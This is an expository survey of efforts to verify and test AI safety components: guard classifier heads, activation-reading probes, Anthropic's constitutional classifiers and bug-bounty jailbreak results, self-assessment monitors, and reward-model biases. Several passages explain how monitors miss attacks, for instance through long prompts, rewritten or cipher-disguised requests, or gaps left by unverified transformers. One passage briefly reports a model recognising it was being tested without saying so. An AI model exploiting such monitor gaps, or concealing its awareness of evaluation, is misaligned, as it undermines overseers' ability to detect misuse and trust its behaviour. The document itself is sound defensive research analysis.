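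Transformers are harder to verify, partly because attention multiplies activations by one another. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether some input makes a transformer encoder give a certain output. No program can decide this in every case for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. If the transformer uses numbers of fixed length, as real computers do, a program can always decide it, but in some settings the problem is provably harder than any NP-complete problem.

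Practical tools therefore approximate each non-linear step with simple upper and lower bounds and pass these on to the next layer. If the bounds on the final output satisfy the property, the network does too. If they don't, the network may still satisfy it.

Suppose an attention layer multiplies q by k, and both lie between 0 and 2. The product is at most 2q and at most 2k. When q = 2 and k = 0, the product is 0, but the first limit is 4. The bounds for the next layer must then include values that never occur, and the excess grows with depth.

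*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reduces the excess by searching for the best mixture of the two limits at each product. In six-layer classifiers of film and business reviews, this certified changes to a word's vector up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. However, it took 11 to 16 minutes per task on average, while the earlier method took about ten seconds.

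The winning tool in the field's annual competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest network in that track has 138 million weights, but it is an image classifier without attention. The problem set designed to test transformers uses networks with at most 76,000 weights. Its designers cut these networks to two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify.

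Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a much larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They asked whether small changes to the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens could change the model's most likely next token. They ruled this out for 45 of 50 prompts when they considered only the 20 leading candidates, and for 20 of 50 with the whole vocabulary. Both results depend on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety.

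The changes were also tiny, at 3% to 7% of the smallest change that replacing one token with another can make. No other text lies that close to the original prompt, so each certificate covers only one real prompt, along with infinitely many points that no prompt can produce.

### Harm has no neighbourhood in text

This problem is specific to language. Changing every pixel of a photograph by one part in 255 leaves the picture looking the same, so a natural specification is that the classifier's label shouldn't change. In text, one word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one, as when "find" becomes "plant" in "How do I find a hidden tracker?" A harmful request can also share almost no words with its Swahili translation. Similarity in wording therefore doesn't determine which prompts deserve the same label.

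One set of problems in the competition avoids this by defining the neighbourhood after an encoder has processed the text. Its designers generate variants of a sentence with the same meaning, use a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier must prove that a classifier with about 4,000 weights gives every point in the box the right label. The proof does not cover the encoder. Kezins and colleagues adapted this approach to guards, but drew their boxes around the activations of many different harmful prompts.

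### The worst corner of a box

Each of their guards is a transformer that turns its input into one activation vector x, followed by a head that computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and the sigmoid σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The guard flags the input if the score is above a threshold τ.

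To define harm, Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 exchanges labeled "harmful" from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless text, and ran them through each guard. For each coordinate i of the activation vector, they recorded the lowest value l<sub>i</sub> and the highest value u<sub>i</sub>. These limits form a box, and the specification requires the guard to flag every point in it.

A box in 4,096 dimensions has about 10<sup>1233</sup> corners, but only one needs checking. The lowest value of z = w · x + b anywhere in the box is

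$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b$$

Each term w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> depends on a single coordinate, and the coordinates in a box vary independently, so the proof can minimize each term separately. If w<sub>i</sub> is positive, the term is lowest at l<sub>i</sub>, and if w<sub>i</sub> is negative, it is lowest at u<sub>i</sub>. Adding up these lowest terms gives a lower bound for every point in the box. The sigmoid increases with z, so every point scores at least σ(z<sub>min</sub>). If σ(z<sub>min</sub>) is above τ, the guard flags every point in the box.

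In an example with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the first coordinate ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.4. The score is lowest at the corner (0.5, 0.4), where z = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. The box can therefore be certified at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

This bound is exact, unlike the bounds for whole transformers. If the worst corner falls below the threshold, the head misclassifies that point, although there may be no prompt that produces it.

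Kezins and colleagues also rotate the box to make it fit more tightly. An unrotated box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a square that includes (1, 0), which is far from both. If one axis runs along the diagonal, the box shrinks to the line segment between the two points. Rotating w in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the proof still holds.

### A failure that was certain in advance

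The three guards are built on BERT and GPT-2, two older, smaller transformers, and on Llama-3.1-8B. Kezins and colleagues trained all the weights of the first two and a rank-16 LoRA adapter for the third. They tried two thresholds for each guard. The usual threshold best balances missed harm against false alarms, and the cautious one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in a test set. They could not certify any guard at either threshold, whether they used a single box or several smaller boxes around clusters of activations.

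They conclude that all three guards have "safety holes" that testing alone can't be trusted to find. But the table shows that the single boxes had no chance of passing:

| Guard | Usual threshold | Cautious threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

A box contains every example used to build it. In each guard, at least one of those examples scored below both thresholds, so the worst corner had to score below them too. Running the 10,000 examples and checking the lowest score would have shown the same result without a proof. This is less certain for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave out isolated examples.

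Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as confirmation that the failures are real and not a by-product of the box's shape. The guards do make mistakes, but the evidence for this comes from ordinary testing. The cautious threshold missed some harm because, by the formula for clean tests, catching all of 100 examples rules out only miss rates above about 3%.

Some of the mistakes may also be disputable. In one of the two exchanges the paper prints, the user's message is a list of insults about women, and the reply is about news articles from Philadelphia. Whether a guard should flag this depends on whether it is meant to judge the message or the reply. The proof takes the dataset's label as given, so if the label is doubtful, the specification is too.

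A developer could always obtain a certificate by lowering the threshold below the worst corner's score. For the GPT-2 guard, the threshold would have to be below 0.002. At a threshold of 0.15, the guard already flagged 83 of 100 harmless test examples, so the certified version would block nearly everything.

### If every known example had passed

If a better guard flagged all 10,000 examples, it would also flag any weighted average of their activations, because the head is linear up to the sigmoid. For example, a point halfway between two activations has a z halfway between theirs, so if both are flagged, the midpoint is too.

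A proof over the box must also cover points that combine the lowest value seen in one coordinate with the highest seen in another, and so on through thousands of coordinates. Suppose a head has 4,096 weights of 1/64 each, and the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of z is then also 1. Among 10,000 examples, each coordinate would range about 4 either side of its average, so z at the worst corner would be 4,096 × 4/64 = 256 below its average. Such a guard could handle every real prompt correctly by a wide margin and still fail the proof.

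The gap is smaller if most of the variation lies in a few directions. Still, a failed box doesn't mean that a dangerous prompt exists, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn the failing point back into text.

A box that passed would be more useful, because the certificate would cover every future prompt whose activation falls inside it, including jailbreaks that nobody has thought of. Kezins and colleagues tested how many new harmful prompts fall inside by building boxes from 9,900 of the examples and checking the other 100. For Llama, only 23% of these were inside, so even a perfect certificate would have left out 77% of new harmful prompts from the same dataset.

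They attribute this to the way larger models spread their representations of harm over a wide region. The number of coordinates may explain much of it. If 9,901 examples come from the same source, the chance that a particular one has the highest or lowest value in a given coordinate is 2/9,901. For a new example to fall inside the box, this must not happen in any of the d coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, the chance is

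$$\left(1-\frac{2}{9901}\right)^{d}$$

GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, which gives 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues report for it. Llama has 4,096, which gives 44%. The remaining difference from 23% may reflect the spread they describe.

By the same formula, a Llama box would need about 160,000 examples to catch 95% of new ones. But adding an example can't shrink the box, so it can't raise the worst corner's score. Covering more prompts therefore makes the certificate harder to obtain. Splitting the Llama box didn't solve the problem, because the smaller boxes caught at most 28% of the held-out harmful examples and were worse at excluding harmless ones.

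### A probability instead of a guarantee

Kezins and colleagues also tried a softer specification. They fitted one to three Gaussian distributions (multidimensional bell curves) to the harmful activations and calculated how much of the fitted distribution the guard would flag. If the activations follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z follows an ordinary bell curve, and the share above the threshold is

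$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-(w\cdot\mu+b)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With several Gaussians, the result is a weighted average of their shares.

In the example with w = (2, −1), suppose the activations centre on the middle of the box, (0.75, 0.2), and each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then z has mean 1.3 and standard deviation 0.45. The guard flags 99.8% of the distribution at a threshold of 0.5 and 84% at 0.7. The box method showed only that the certificate holds at 0.5 and fails at 0.7.

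| Guard | Gaussian share, usual threshold | Gaussian share, cautious threshold | Share of 100 harmful test examples flagged, usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |

These percentages are exact for the fitted curves but not for real prompts. The Llama guard flagged all 100 harmful test examples, which would be almost impossible if it missed 20% of such prompts. The BERT guard flagged 86, while the fitted Gaussian predicted 55. The Gaussian probably fits poorly in both cases. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between coordinates because they had too few examples to estimate them.

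BERT's certified share at the cautious threshold of 0.13 rounds to 100%, but the guard still missed at least one of the 10,000 known examples, which scored 0.070.

A simpler method is to count how many of the 10,000 examples the guard flags. If the examples are a random sample, the count gives the true share to within about one percentage point, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The Gaussian calculation would be more useful for estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample, but those estimates depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a poor fit distorts them most.

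### The transformer in front of the head

Even a certificate with a perfect result would start from the activation vector and leave out the roughly eight billion weights that compute it in the Llama guard. It would also leave out part of the small component, because the LoRA adapter works inside the transformer.

A jailbreak in cipher could get through by producing an activation outside the box, and the certificate would still be true. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they verify only the head, and that their guarantee doesn't cover kinds of harm missing from their examples, such as help with weapons or self-harm. Verifying only the head would leave the same gap if the head took its input from the activations of the model it guards, since those also come from an unverified transformer.

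### Proofs about complete but tiny networks

Researchers can prove things about a complete transformer if it is very small and its task has an exact specification. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy.

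Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs by using an explanation of how the network works. They found that attention weight grows about 3.4 times with each increase of 1 in a number's value, so the largest number dominates, and that the network then copies the number it attends to most. Because attention produces a weighted average, they could prove that if the network answers correctly on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it also answers correctly on more varied ones. Other proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter still.

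| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete. Each matrix in the network contains small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. In one calculation, this assumption made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. Even a one-layer network therefore has the same problem as the bounds for deep transformers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate and simple one should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

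Later work has used even smaller networks. *AlgZoo*, published in 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Many of them read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. ARC asks for an explanation good enough to work out a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on samples.

This works very well for a network with 10 parameters and two input numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions in which the network is linear and checked each one. The only significant errors come from a slight tilt in the boundary between the two answers. From that tilt, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC says it also more or less understands a network with 32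 parameters.

The next network it studied closely has only 432 parameters, but its attempts on that network have so far failed. The Llama guard's head has about ten times as many parameters, yet its worst case takes one line of arithmetic because the head is linear up to the sigmoid. The smaller network applies 16 ReLUs at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2<sup>160</sup> combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The number of non-linear steps can therefore matter far more for a proof than the number of parameters.

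ARC has explained 5 of the 16 neurons in this network. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, and others help compute what the largest would be if one number were left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But the handmade network has 22 neurons, and ARC can't match most of the trained network's neurons to them. ARC also hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximate descriptions of the five neurons.

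ARC has therefore set a more modest goal of estimating the accuracy from the weights as precisely as random sampling does with the same computation. It would consider even this a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

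## Guards that read the activations of the model they guard

A guard that runs as a separate model may fail to interpret a request that the base model interprets well, and no proof about the guard's last layer can fix this. For example, if a user writes in Tajik to ask for help with a nerve agent, a large chat model may process Tajik well enough to answer, while a guard a hundred times smaller may extract almost none of the text's meaning. A guard as large as the base model would interpret more, but running it on every conversation would roughly double the computation.

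Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. The theorem concerns filters without access to the model's weights and activations, but it doesn't imply that a filter with access would succeed. The models in the proof are contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't show that filters fail for the models people use today.

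The practical response has been to let the guard read the base model's activations. The base model already computes them to write its answer, so a guard that reuses them can be very small and still benefit from the large model's processing of the text.

### An adapter that reads but doesn't write

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, developed such guards at Apple. A LoRA adapter changes the activations of the model it is attached to. A developer who used one to turn the base model into a guard would therefore have to run the model twice, once to answer and once to judge. A disentangled safety adapter runs beside the base model and computes a score

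$$\hat s = S\big(h(x,y)\big)$$

where h(x, y) stands for the base model's activations on prompt x and answer y. The adapter adds nothing to those activations, so the base model computes exactly what it would have computed without it.

The team built three versions of the guard for Qwen2.5-7B. The simplest is a linear probe, a single linear layer that turns activations into a score. Another is a stack of small non-linear layers that receives the base model's activations at every layer. The largest is a 25-million-parameter miniature copy of the base model, which also receives the activations at every layer. For comparison, the team trained the same miniature as a standalone guard that receives only the text, and a full-size guard with 7 billion parameters.

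They trained and tested each guard separately on four labelled datasets. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a guard scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one.

| Guard | Extra computation | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe answers | Invented content in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, 25 million | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
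| Small non-linear layers | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Miniature with activations | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Standalone, 7 billion | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The two miniatures differ mainly in whether they receive the activations, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much the activations help. For invented content, receiving the activations cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 39% to 12%. For unsafe prompts and answers, the share fell only from 10% to 7%. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper reports a largest relative gain in AUC of 53%, compared with 44% for the figures above.

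The linear probe is the easiest version to inspect. It gets most of the benefit on hate speech and invented content, but none on unsafe prompts and answers, which are closest to what a misuse guard has to catch. Only the larger adapters beat the standalone miniature on those, and a 25-million-parameter transformer is too complex to understand by quick inspection.

Krishna and colleagues warn that they may not have found the best way to train the 7-billion-parameter guard, so the adapters' small lead over it may not be real. They also didn't test any of the guards on jailbreaks.

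### Switching safety on when the guard asks for it

An adapter of this kind can also change what the model writes. At each step, the base model and the adapter both score every possible next token, and the software mixes the two sets of scores:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, z_{\text{base}}+(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{adapter}}\big)$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the guard labels the prompt safe, λ is 1 and the adapter has no influence. If the guard labels it unsafe, λ drops to a value that the developer chooses.

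It is easy to prove that the adapter in this design can have side effects only on prompts that the guard flags, because when λ = 1 the output probabilities are exactly the base model's. Steering vectors had dozens of side effects because every later layer could use their output. Here the effects of the safety training stay local, which was the condition for re-verifying code with little effort in the seL4 project.

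The tests used Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. Ordinary safety training with LoRA cut its score on StrongREJECT by 93%, but the model kept only 90% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. When the guard switched on one of the new adapters instead, the StrongREJECT score fell by the same 93%, the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench score, and computation increased by less than 2%.

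Some of the 93% improvement may come from poor writing rather than refusals, because StrongREJECT gives unhelpful answers low scores. In that setting λ was 0 for flagged prompts, so the adapter determined every word of those answers, and without the guard its MT-Bench scores had fallen quickly as λ approached 0. Harmless questions that set off the guard would get the same poor writing. If the guard misses a harmful request, λ stays at 1 and Zephyr answers as if it had no safety component.

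### A linear probe in production

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with guards it calls constitutional classifiers. It trains them on artificial conversations based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

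Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present a much cheaper system that starts with a linear probe. At each token t, the probe computes

$$z_t = W\cdot\psi_t + b$$

where ψ<sub>t</sub> is one long vector made by joining the activations from all layers. For a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, W has 188,416 weights. Scoring a token takes about 377,000 operations, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion weights.

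Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge every token as it appears. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag those. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

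where z̄<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the last one gets 99.5% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for calling the first two harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting makes a single confident false alarm very costly.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the conversation to a second guard, which Anthropic made by training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller language models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second guard's.

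On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second, larger guard. The rest got no second check, so a harmful request that the probe scores too low gets through even if the larger guard would have caught it.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs that Anthropic tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

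| Design | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger guard | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system saves much computation. If the design with separate guards uses about as much computation as the 2025 original, the new system adds about 0.8% to the computation needed to run the model.

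The 0.05% refusal rate is an upper limit on false refusals, since some of the refused requests presumably deserved it. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the two designs without a probe refused slightly less than the new one, so the probe doesn't explain most of the drop.

### What 1,736 hours of attacks showed

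Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for breaking the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

This is the best result of the four, but the counts are small. If the new system were as vulnerable per attempt as the design with separate guards, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be found in the new system. The comparison with the other two designs is even weaker. The formula for clean tests also doesn't apply to the 198,000 attempts, because the testers learned from each failure and so weren't drawing prompts at random.

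The attackers' skill also matters. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, against the design that pairs a small guard with a larger one. They needed considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report only bounty programme results for the system with the probe.

Anthropic also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through, no matter how good the classifiers were. For the same reason, Anderson required a reference monitor to check every request.

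### Does the probe add anything a separate guard lacks?

There is good reason to expect reading the base model's activations to help a guard. An attacker can disguise a request so thoroughly that an outside guard can't recognise it, but the base model still has to decode the request to give a useful answer, so its activations should contain some trace of what the user really wants.

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 saved conversations from attackers whose work they had not used in training. The probe that read the activations of every layer let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a separate guard about a third the size of the Haiku guard and nearly as well as the Haiku guard itself, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

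The probe's scores also agreed less with the Haiku guard's than the two separate guards' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than averaging the two separate guards. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe uses information the separate guards lack. That may be right, but a linear formula might make different mistakes from a transformer even if both had the same information. They also chose the averaging weights on the conversations they tested on. The Apple team's comparison of two nearly identical miniatures is cleaner evidence, though it didn't involve attacks.

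### The limits of the training examples

Even if the activations contain the necessary information, the probe has to learn where to find it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes can fail badly at this. They trained probes at Google DeepMind on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

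A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, because the ordinary tokens in a long prompt outweigh the suspicious ones. Suppose a short prompt has 100 suspicious tokens that score 3 and 100 ordinary tokens that score −1. The average is 1, and the probe flags the prompt. If the same 100 suspicious tokens appear among 899,900 ordinary ones, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack.

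Using the highest smoothed score instead of the average reduced misses on long prompts to 2%. But a long text has many chances to score high by accident, and this version flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, shows the effect of the examples most clearly:

| Attention probe trained on | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
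|---|---|---|
| Short prompts only | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Short and long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The base model was the same in both cases and only the training examples changed, so the information was available from the start. Adding the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so the team looked for probe designs that could handle long prompts after training only on short ones. The probe they selected missed only 3% of long attacks.

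The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten to look less suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when asked to classify the same prompts. It also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with the probe's 7%, so part of the gap in missed attacks may exist because Gemini flags prompts more readily. The rest of the gap suggests that Gemini can recognise attacks that the probe misses when reading the model's own activations.

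Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used on about 8% of prompts, gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. They say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

### What one can check about the head

An auditor can write down a linear probe completely and prove exact statements about it, as with the last layer of any guard. For example, if a score is m above the threshold, the activations have to move by at least

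$$\frac{m}{\|W\|}$$

before the probe changes its verdict. With m = 3 and a W of length 0.5, the distance is 6. But the auditor can't say which changes to the prompt would move the activations that far, because that depends on every layer of the base model.

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with an average over 16 tokens, but in deployment they replace it with an exponential moving average, which updates a single running number at each token. The change is convenient and probably harmless, but even with formulas this simple, a proof about the one used in training would not automatically cover the one used in deployment.

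The probe is also specific to one base model. Anthropic's experiments used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe reads those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training the same model further can also make an old probe less accurate, as it did in the SaLoRA study. A separate guard that reads only text doesn't have this problem, though it is still worth testing on a new model's answers.

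The labels are another weak point. In the experiments, Anthropic trained its probe on the scores of a larger classifier, which had been trained on synthetic conversations, so the probe only approximates that classifier's harm scores.

### Newer monitors are larger again

Some newer methods use far more of the base model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations. After Claude answers, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief report on whether the request was harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the software keeps the intermediate results from processing the conversation.

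For Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. That is 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which would be far too many for blocking, but Anthropic uses the method as one layer among several. It has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The guard here is the entire model, so there is no small part to verify.

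Other tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Such descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to train a linear probe to detect. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

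Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

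## Scoring every one-token answer with ten reward models

A reward model is unusually easy to test completely because it gives each answer a single score, normally the same one every time. With a finite list of answers, a tester can score them all and sort them from best to worst. A chat model can answer the same question in many ways, so a tester has to sample its answers and judge each one.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question. They took the idea of exhaustive testing from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who had pointed out that one can test a mathematical function on every 32-bit floating-point number because there are only about four billion of them.

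This test covers more of the component than the certificate for a guard's last layer did. A reward model also ends in a small head, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tries to correct the model's biases by editing only that head. But scoring an answer runs the whole model, including the billions of weights before the head. So the sorted list describes the complete reward model, though only for the prompt and answers tested.

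### Ten models and one question

Christian and colleagues chose ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine were in the top twenty and had 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family.

The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers were all the tokens in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. These include words and word fragments in many languages, emoji, blank spaces and pieces of code. Each model runs once per token, so one question takes about 1.8 million runs across the ten models.

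An ordinary language model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a single run. Christian and colleagues also ranked tokens by these probabilities but found the results messier, with common opening words such as "The" and "A" near the top.

The highest-scoring tokens are called optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but they ranked tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

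The bottoms of the lists differ even more. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens are largely slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's are mostly fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, a non-slur word for gay people had the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary, and only a piece of code scored lower.

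### How far the models agree with one another and with people

To compare the models with human judgments, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons between more than 7,000 items, mostly Wikipedia article titles. The reward models scored every item as an answer to a similar question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

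Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs. The average between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

The top-ranked answer was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. All of these models did well on the same leaderboard, so reward models with good benchmark scores aren't necessarily interchangeable.

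Some items had very different ranks:

| Item | Rank among users | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. I also wouldn't expect a good reward model to give a high score for naming any ethnic group as the greatest thing ever. But an average rank in the lowest eighth of the list is hard to defend, especially since the models ranked the Holocaust considerably higher than the users, who put it last.

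Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores are a side effect of training for harmlessness. If the answers that raters reject often mention certain groups, a reward model may learn to penalise the mention itself, as hate-speech detectors have done. The explanation is plausible, but the developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to check it.

### Asking for the worst thing instead

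Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, which helps to show what a low score means. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, including much of the computer code, and a few scored well on both, such as "depends" and "impossible". The models therefore did not treat the two questions as opposites. If they had, the worst answers to one would have been the best answers to the other.

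This is partly sensible, since "depends" is a fair answer to either question and a fragment of code answers neither. It also affects how to read the scores for groups of people. In a separate search of short answers, a word for Jewish people was among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. The low score on the "worst" question is desirable, but the two results together suggest that the model penalises mentioning the group, whatever the answer implies about it.

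The wording of the question also affected how much scores differed between words of similar sentiment. Christian and colleagues used a published list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive) and fitted separate lines to the scores of negative and positive words. For the "greatest" question, the line was steeper for positive words in eight of ten models, so the difference between a good word and a very good one changed the score more than the difference between a bad word and a very bad one. For the "worst" question, the line was steeper for negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models.

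Common words also tended to get higher scores. The tendency was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, though, and after Christian and colleagues allowed for this, the counts were two, five and eight. For the "best" question, most of the apparent preference for common words may be a preference for positive ones. The remaining effect is harder to justify, because how common a word is has little to do with how good an answer it is. Christian and colleagues suspect it comes from the base model, which learned during pre-training to give common words a high probability.

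### What sampling would have missed

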